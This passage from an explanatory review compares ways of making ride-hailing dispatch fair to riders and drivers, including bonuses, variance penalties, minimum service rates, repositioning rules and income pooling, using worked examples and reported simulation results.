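Two of the researchers, Kumar and Yeoh, later developed a more general method, GIFF, in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025). GIFF estimates how much each assignment would change the chosen fairness measure, then compares this with the gain from giving the same request to someone else, which discourages giving more to those already well off. In a simulated Manhattan morning, GIFF balanced total service and equal rates for riders better than the original Simple Incentives. With penalties removed from both methods, the two performed about equally well for riders, so the approximations in the simple bonus do little harm.

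### A minimum, the worst-off area or the variance

A platform could also set a minimum service rate for every area, maximise the rate of the worst-off area, or subtract a penalty for variance from its usual objective. These rules can lead to very different choices. Imagine a platform with four possible plans:

| | Centre (1,000 requests) | Suburb (100 requests) | Trips in total |
|---|---|---|---|
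| Plan 1 | 80% | 40% | 840 |
| Plan 2 | 76% | 60% | 820 |
| Plan 3 | 65% | 65% | 715 |
| Plan 4 | 40% | 40% | 440 |

Plan 1 gives the most trips. If every area must have a rate of at least 55%, Plan 2 gives the most. Plan 3 maximises the worst-off area's rate, but it gains only five suburban trips over Plan 2 and loses 110 in the centre. Minimising the variance alone doesn't favour Plan 3 over Plan 4, because the variance is zero in both, as it would be if nobody got a ride.

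Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, therefore add drivers' income to their variance penalty, "to avoid making all success rates 0". Their objective is

Σ π<sub>i</sub> − λ × var(h<sub>j</sub>/k<sub>j</sub>)

where π<sub>i</sub> is the income of driver *i*, and h<sub>j</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> are the requests served and made in neighbourhood *j*. They divided New York into ten neighbourhoods and grouped trips only by where they began.

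In their simulation, other objectives helped the worst-served neighbourhood more than this penalty did. With 50 drivers, an objective that evened out drivers' incomes gave the highest service rate, both in that neighbourhood and overall. Raman and colleagues think this was because it favoured shorter, cheaper trips, which left time for more of them. With 200 drivers, maximising the number of requests served gave the highest rate both there and overall.

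The variance penalty is also awkward to run. Each additional trip changes a long-run rate less than the one before, so a penalty with a fixed weight gradually loses effect, and changing the weight requires retraining the value function. The bonus in Simple Incentives depends on how far behind a group is, so it does not fade, and engineers can adjust β while the system is running. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, SI(+) was about as fair to riders as the variance penalty and served many more of them. The version of Simple Incentives with penalties did worse than Raman and colleagues' method at a total service rate of about 65%.

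### Areas with few requests or no drivers

All of these rules become less reliable in quiet areas, where one or two requests can change the rate completely:

| Rule | An area with two requests, both unserved | An area that no driver can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | The next rider gets the largest possible bonus | There is no match to add the bonus to |
| Minimum rate | One more request, if served, raises the rate from 0% to 33% | The platform cannot meet the minimum |
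| Worst-off area's rate | This area alone decides the result | The result is zero whatever happens elsewhere |
| Variance penalty | The area counts as much as the busiest one | Serving other areas less reduces the variance |

Larger areas or longer records make the rates steadier, but they can hide a badly served neighbourhood inside a well-served district. An area with no requests has no service rate. *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (Zhou, Sherkat-Masoumi and Bodur, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that every group makes some requests every day.

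Their study concerns cars that customers drive themselves, but its treatment of impossible targets would also work for ride-hailing. The system is allowed to miss the minimum rate, but it incurs a heavy penalty for the shortfall. If the target is 60% and the best possible rate is 45%, the penalty still pushes the system toward 45%.

Maximising the worst-off rider's chance of a match does not help choose between matchings if even one rider cannot be matched. *Efficiency, Fairness, and Stability in Non-Commercial Peer-to-Peer Ridesharing* (2021) notes that the lowest chance is then always zero. It proposes drawing the matching by lottery so that every rider who can be matched has some chance. For example, two riders who compete for one driver might each have a 50% chance. The lottery does not help a rider whom no driver can reach.

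An unreachable area can weaken the protection that Simple Incentives gives other areas. Suppose two areas have service rates of 60% and 90%, so their average is 75%. Riders in the first area get a bonus of 0.15β. If the platform adds a third area whose rate stays at 0%, the average falls to 50%. The first area is now above average and loses its bonus, although its service rate is still 60%.

### Getting cars to the area

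Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough β will raise the worst-served group's rate. The proof assumes that each car accepts at most one request per batch, and that some car not already assigned to a rider in the group can reach one of the group's unserved riders. If every car is too far away, no bonus can raise the group's rate.

Matching can bring cars to an area indirectly, by serving more riders who want to go there. Simple Incentives does this to some extent because its groups include the destination. If the platform rarely serves trips into a suburb, those trips get a bonus, and each one leaves a free car there. Grouping by pickup area alone, as Raman and colleagues do, would not have this effect.

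The direct solution is repositioning, or sending empty cars to places where riders may need them, but this can take cars away from quiet areas. *RideSkill* (2026) reports that sending idle cars to high-demand regions made results more equal between vehicles, which is a measure of fairness to drivers rather than riders.

*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that keeps free cars spread out. The rule measures the spread by entropy, which is highest when the cars are evenly distributed, and requires at least a set fraction *p* of the maximum. At *p* = 0, cars can follow demand freely. The rule excludes places such as rivers and parks, but counts other areas even if they have no recorded requests.

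The rule was tested in a simulation of central Shenzhen with 18,000 cars. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of cars with riders by less than 5% in the best case, but the reduction grew sharply when the rule required a much more even spread. Demand in this part of the city was already fairly balanced, so the same rule might cause a larger reduction across a whole metropolitan area.

The team also simulated a sudden rise in demand in a quiet part of the city, such as after a concert. When 1,300 people there requested a ride within an hour, the systems with the spread rule served 70% to 85% of them. Without repositioning, or with two standard repositioning methods, 30% to 40% got a ride. A system trained to follow normal demand, with no spread rule, did worst. With 5,200 requests, even the systems with the rule served fewer than half.

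Another approach is to keep following demand but give some areas more weight. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, simulated 2,000 cars in Manhattan. Their system applies a penalty for each predicted unserved request, multiplied by a weight between 0.9 and 1. The weights tend to be higher on the outskirts and in areas with more poverty and larger minority populations.

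Most of the study's gains were in waiting times, and the effect on unserved requests was tiny. Guo and colleagues ran the system with 17 different demand forecasts, with and without the weights. The weights lowered the share of unserved requests in 11 cases and raised it in four, but never changed it by more than 0.06 percentage points. There was little room to improve, since only about 1.8% of requests went unserved. The study does not report how unserved requests were distributed between areas.

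Jusup and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both assume that drivers go where the system sends them. Human drivers may refuse, so a platform would probably have to pay them to go. Guo and colleagues mention that Lyft pays drivers a bonus for accepting rides that begin in underserved areas, which it calls "Power Zones". The bonus makes these rides more attractive but doesn't guarantee any service rate. The papers in which DiDi, Lyft and Uber describe their matching systems mention no bonus or minimum based on an area's service rate, although a company could use one without publishing it. Guo and colleagues suggest that governments could also set the weights for each area.

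### Does fairness mean fewer trips?

A rule that changes the best-scoring match lowers the total score for that batch, but it does not necessarily lower the number of trips over a day. The scores rely on imperfect estimates of future demand, and a car sent to a neglected area may get more trips there than the system predicted.

Kumar and colleagues tried 175 combinations of settings for fairness to riders and drivers. Fifteen, all with small bonuses, beat NeurADP on total service and all four fairness measures. Some of these results could be due to chance, because they tested so many combinations on a single day's requests. Still, the results suggest that a modest bonus can improve fairness with very little loss of service. The fairest combination, however, served far fewer riders.

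*Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms* (Nanda, Xu and Sankararaman, 2019) presents an algorithm that lets a platform choose how to balance profit and fairness during peak hours, when drivers can be selective about riders. The algorithm has one setting for profit, α, and another for fairness, β. It guarantees at least α/e of the best possible profit and β/e of the best possible fairness, where *e* is about 2.72. With both settings at 0.5, each guarantee is only about 18%, though typical results could be much better than this worst case.

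### Equal because the better-off area gets less

Equal rates are a poor goal if the platform reaches them by serving the better-served area less without helping anyone else. The original Simple Incentives can do this. Suppose a centre rider scores 0.2 and the only free driver has no other request in reach. If the centre's service rate is 15 percentage points above average and β is 2, the penalty is 0.3 and the rider's score falls to −0.1. Leaving the driver idle then scores highest, which narrows the gap between the areas without giving any suburban rider an extra trip.

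SI(+) prevents this because it never lowers a rider's score. It can still give a scarce driver to a suburban rider instead of one in the centre, but one of them still gets a ride. Kumar and colleagues found that SI(+) generally gave better combinations of fairness and total service. The version with penalties came closer to equal rates at the extreme, but it lost more trips.

A minimum service rate gives the platform no reason to cut service in areas already above it, except to free drivers for areas below it. Maximising the worst-off area's rate neither rewards nor discourages cuts elsewhere that don't help that area. If the suburb's rate is 60%, a rate of 76% in the centre scores the same as 60%, so the platform needs a second goal, such as total trips, to choose between them.

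### People who have stopped asking

An area's service rate can rise simply because disappointed riders have stopped asking, and its bonus then shrinks. Suppose the platform serves ten trips a week in a badly served town, the average rate across all groups stays at 75%, and the system calculates each rate from the latest week:

| Requests from the town per week | Trips served | Service rate | Bonus for each rider |
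|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 25% | +0.50β |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | +0.25β |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | −0.25β |

The riders go from a large bonus to a penalty even though the town gets no extra trips. SI(+) would avoid the penalty, but the riders would still lose the bonus. A minimum service rate has the same weakness, because the town eventually appears to meet it.

Kumar and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both warn that poor service could drive riders away and make service even worse. Neither study tests this, because both simulate a fixed set of recorded trips. Guo and colleagues' weights would not solve the problem, because they multiply predicted requests. If an area is predicted to have no requests, the penalty for neglecting it is zero, whatever its weight.

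Jusup and colleagues' simulation shows that a high service rate can be misleading in a quiet area. On a normal evening, very few people requested a ride in one corner of the region, and every repositioning method served all of them. When 1,300 people requested rides there during a simulated surge, the standard methods served 30% to 40% of them. The team's spread rule doesn't rely on past requests, but it only limits how concentrated the free cars are across the whole region. It doesn't guarantee that a particular quiet area has enough cars for everyone who might want one.

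A platform could instead compare completed trips in each area with the number of people who open the app there, or with the number who live there. Counting app openings would include people who were only checking the price and miss anyone who had deleted the app. Counting residents would include people who had deleted the app, but someone would have to decide how many rides to expect a neighbourhood to need.

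## Do equal waiting times help riders who never get a car?

Rules based on the service rate count every request. Some researchers instead define fairness by how long riders wait. A rider who gives up is never picked up, so the designer has to decide what waiting time, if any, to record for that request.

Imagine two areas where the riders who get a car wait three minutes on average. Drivers serve 95% of requests in Area A but only 40% in Area B. The average wait depends on how the platform counts everyone else:

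| How unserved riders count | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Until they gave up, after 2 minutes | 2.95 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Until they gave up, after 5 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| At a fixed maximum of 10 minutes | 3.35 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 2 minutes, plus a charge worth 15 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

Leaving unserved riders out makes the two areas look equally well served. Counting their waiting time until they gave up accurately records the time they spent, but if they left after two minutes, Area B appears to have the shorter wait.

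A waiting-time measure can distinguish riders who never get a car from those who do if it assigns each unserved rider a fixed maximum wait or adds a separate penalty. As with penalties in single matching decisions, the maximum or penalty must be large enough that losing a rider never scores better than serving one.

A platform could avoid choosing a value by reporting the share of all riders who get a car within, say, five minutes. If every pickup in the example happens within five minutes, the shares are 95% and 40%.

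The *RideSkill* paper, on a 2026 system for shared rides, reports the average wait separately from the share of requests served. In simulations covering 12 different hours of the day, the system served 92% of requests on average, with an average wait of 1.12 minutes. In tests with one to four seats per car, it served 56%, with an average wait of 1.22 minutes. The share of unserved requests was therefore 44% instead of 8%, while the average wait was only six seconds longer.

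### What counts as a fair wait in HCRide?

*HCRide* is a dispatch system that tries to shorten waits and make them fairer while respecting where drivers like to work. Within a region, its standard is that riders who request a car in the same hour should wait equally long. Between regions, it allows different waits. Each region has a benchmark wait, which should be proportional to

C = β × (usual number of passengers) ÷ (number of drivers who prefer to work there)

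where β is a factor the designer can adjust.

Suppose a business district has 200 passengers in a typical hour and 100 drivers who like working there, while a suburb has 50 passengers and 5 such drivers. If β is the same for both, C is 2 in the district and 10 in the suburb. A ten-minute wait in the suburb then counts as just as fair as a two-minute wait in the district. This reflects the supply of drivers, but it also means that longer waits count as fair when they result from drivers disliking an area.

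Losing riders would make this benchmark stricter if the passenger counts include only served requests. For example, if the suburb's drivers serve 20 of the 50 passengers, C falls to 4 and the fair wait falls to four minutes, but that target applies only to the 20 people who get a car.

The driver who serves a request receives this reward:

r = −(1 − α) × (the rider's wait) − α × (average squared gap between waits and the benchmark)

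The average covers the passengers in that region and hour, and α sets the weight on fairness. Because the differences from the benchmark are squared, one rider who waits nine minutes longer than the benchmark counts as much as 81 riders who each wait one minute longer. This term also lowers the reward when a rider waits less than the benchmark.

The *HCRide* paper does not mention riders who cancel or time out, so it gives no waiting time for them. Taken literally, the formula gives an unserved request a reward of zero, which is higher than the negative reward for serving one. Suppose ten people request a car in a region with a benchmark of three minutes. Nine would wait three minutes, and the tenth would wait 12. With α at 0.5, serving all ten gives a total reward of −60, while serving only the nine gives −13.5.

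The system cannot easily exploit this, because it has no option to send nobody. For each request, a neural network scores the free drivers within a certain range and turns the scores into probabilities, and the driver it selects always accepts. A designer who added an option to hold or refuse requests, as DiDi has in other systems, would first need to assign a value to lost riders. The paper does not describe what happens when a rider has no driver in range.

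### Drivers' preferences and the results

*HCRide* infers each driver's preferences from the places they have visited. It sorts regions into those the driver visits often, those close enough to be acceptable, and the rest. A trip that ends in one of the remaining regions receives a penalty based on the distance to the nearest region the driver likes.

The system maximises the total reward while keeping the total cost below a limit. It does this by maximising

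total reward − λ × (total cost − limit)

and adjusting λ as it learns. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises, and the system gives more weight to drivers' preferences. Two further networks, called critics, estimate future rewards and future costs separately. The network that chooses drivers learns from both estimates, in small steps so that its behaviour doesn't change too abruptly.

The effect of drivers' preferences on waiting time depends on where the rider is going. If nearby drivers all dislike the destination, the system may send a driver from further away who doesn't mind it, and the rider waits longer. That is better than getting no driver, but it puts part of the burden of drivers' preferences on riders with unpopular destinations.

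The team tested the system on 1.07 million requests served by 1,200 vehicles in Shenzhen in 2021, and on 214,000 served by 800 vehicles in New York in 2024. These are the reductions compared with a method that minimises total waiting in each time slot without looking ahead, with Shenzhen first and New York second:

| Method | Average wait | Unfairness between regions | Unfairness within regions | Trips to places the driver dislikes |
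|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-TRPO, an earlier learning method with a cost limit | 3.8%, 5.2% | 8.6%, 10.4% | 9.8%, 15.4% | 12.7%, 15.8% |
| Same system, aiming for equal waits everywhere | 5.3%, 7.0% | 7.0%, 10.0% | 7.3%, 10.9% | 19.2%, 22.5% |
| Same system, aiming to help the worst-off | 5.4%, 7.1% | 10.0%, 13.3% | 11.4%, 14.3% | 19.8%, 23.9% |
| Full system | 5.5%, 7.2% | 13.4%, 15.1% | 16.7%, 20.0% | 19.5%, 24.4% |

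The team also compared it with four unconstrained learning methods and one more constrained method. The full system had the shortest and fairest waits in both cities. In Shenzhen, trips to places the driver disliked fell from 18.2% of the total to about 14.7%, just below the team's limit of 15%.

The fairness measures use the variance of waits, which exaggerates the improvement. If they are plain variances, a 13.4% reduction means the typical gap between regions shrank by only about 7%.

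The data include only real requests that got a car, so riders who gave up are missing. The team also doesn't report what share of requests got a car in the simulations. The results are good evidence that waits became shorter and more even among riders who got a car, but they don't show whether more riders got one.

### Reporting lost riders separately

Guo and colleagues measure fairness by how much waits vary between zones of Manhattan, and they report the share of unserved riders separately. In one of their simulations, a fairer demand forecast reduced the standard deviation of waits from 22.5 to 21.1 seconds, the average wait from 89.8 to 89.4 seconds, and the unserved share from 1.79% to 1.75%.

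Another version of the forecast reduced the standard deviation of waits to 21.8 seconds, but the average wait rose to 90.0 seconds and the unserved share to 1.82%. Both increases are tiny and could be due to chance. Still, someone who looked only at the standard deviation would have counted this version as an improvement for riders.

Guo and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much waiting times vary between neighbourhoods. Areas A and B would meet such a limit if it covered only completed pickups. A platform could also meet it by turning away the riders furthest from a car, so governments would need to set a minimum service rate as well.

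### A long-term fairness model for drivers

Much of the research on fair dispatch is about drivers' incomes. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists unequal waits among the industry's fairness problems, but its model equalises drivers' earnings over a week.

A small neural network first forecasts how many requests each pair of places will produce in each hour of the next seven days. The dispatch system then uses these forecasts in *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each possible action in each state. Each driver is an agent, and a central controller assigns the requests. A driver's reward for a trip, called its utility, is the trip distance minus the distance to the pickup. The system combines all the drivers' utilities into one score:

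total utility − λω × (variance of utility between drivers)

Kang and colleagues set λ to 1 and ω to 0.6. Suppose two drivers can serve three riders, each with a trip worth 10. If each driver serves one rider, both get 10 and the score is 20. If one driver also serves the third rider, the drivers get 20 and 10. The variance is then 25, so the score falls to 30 − 0.6 × 25 = 15. The system therefore scores higher when it leaves the third rider without a car.

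But if the forecast includes a fourth rider later in the week, both drivers can finish with 20, for a score of 40. Serving the third rider now is then worthwhile, even though it temporarily makes the drivers' earnings unequal.

The model does not average waiting times, so a rider who cancels or times out is not counted in an average. In the model, drivers always accept requests and nobody cancels. The system can leave a driver without a request, and an unserved request adds nothing to anyone's utility. A rider whose pickup is longer than the trip has negative utility, so total utility is higher if that rider is not served.

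The team tested the model on Manhattan taxi trips from 2016, against a simple greedy method and three earlier fair-dispatch methods. The new model had 12% higher total utility, at 95,824, and 15% lower variance than the best of these, which was by Raman and colleagues. Without the forecast, the variance was 80% higher. That version was fairer over one or two days, but the full model was fairer over three days or more.

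Removing the fairness term had a much larger effect, raising total utility about 23-fold to 2,194,901. The fairness term must have led to fewer trips, shorter trips, longer drives to pickups or some mixture of these. Kang and colleagues don't report how many requests each version served, so we can't tell how many riders went without a car because of it.

The balance between the terms depends heavily on the units, because variance grows with the square of earnings. With the published weights, the version without the fairness term would score about −1.6 billion, which is worse than the score of zero for serving nobody. If the team had kept those weights but measured distance in units a thousand times larger, the version without the fairness term would have scored 588 and the fair one 96, reversing their order. The team chose ω to bring the two terms into a similar range, but a platform that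 copied the formula with different units could get a very different service.

### When does equal pay for drivers help riders?

In the simulation by Raman and colleagues, evening out drivers' incomes also helped riders when there were 50 drivers, but not when there were 200. With 50 drivers, it probably helped because it favoured short trips, which left drivers time for more trips.

They price a trip at its length in minutes plus 5. Imagine two drivers who have each earned 50, one of whom is now free. We can ignore future earnings and give the variance a weight of 1/6, one of the values in the study:

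| Next trip | Fare | Variance in incomes afterwards | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 35 | 306 | 35 − 51 = −16 |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 56 | 15 − 9 = +6 |

The long trip pays more but makes the drivers' incomes much less equal, so the system favors the short one. With 200 drivers, there are too few short trips for everyone, and the same penalty for unequal incomes makes drivers less likely to take the long trips that remain.

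Other tests fit this explanation. With 50 drivers and a quarter of the usual demand, equalising incomes still served the most riders, but by a smaller margin.

This form of driver fairness could help someone like rider B, whose short trip pays little. Riders with long trips would be at risk of going unserved, although the study doesn't report service rates by trip length. Drivers gained little, because their incomes became more equal mainly by falling. The lowest earners made no more under any other objective than under the one that maximised the number of requests served.

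Choosing the driver who has earned least can also make riders wait longer. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a study by Sühr and colleagues that used data on 1,462 drivers in an Asian city. Sending the lowest-earning driver first made incomes almost equal but gave riders the worst service, measured by distance to their driver. Optimising for both drivers and riders did better on income equality and on waits, because drivers happened to end up in better places for later requests. This distance exists only for riders who get a driver, so the measure also needs a separate value for riders who don't.

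### Sharing income without changing the matches

Fairness to drivers doesn't have to affect which riders get a car. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) prove this in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* for a platform whose drivers are interchangeable. The platform can maximise its own reward plus drivers' average earnings, as long as it doesn't favour particular drivers when it assigns jobs. For example, it could choose at random between two drivers in the same position.

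The proof concerns drivers' expected earnings, so one driver may still earn more than another in a given week. Real drivers also differ in where they live and when they work. The model has no fairness measure for riders and treats their demand as a resource for drivers to share.

Raman and colleagues propose pooling drivers' income after trips end. Each driver keeps a fixed share and pays the rest into a fund, which goes to drivers who earned less than their contribution to total income. That contribution is the average amount by which adding the driver raises the income of each possible group of other drivers. If drivers keep 90% of their earnings, one who doubles this contribution still gets about 80% more pay, so drivers have a strong reason to keep working.

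If drivers behave as before, pooling doesn't change the matches, so no rider would lose a car because of it, and rider B still wouldn't get one. In the earlier example, serving B reduced the two drivers' expected total from $72 to $69, and pooling only changes how the drivers divide the total.
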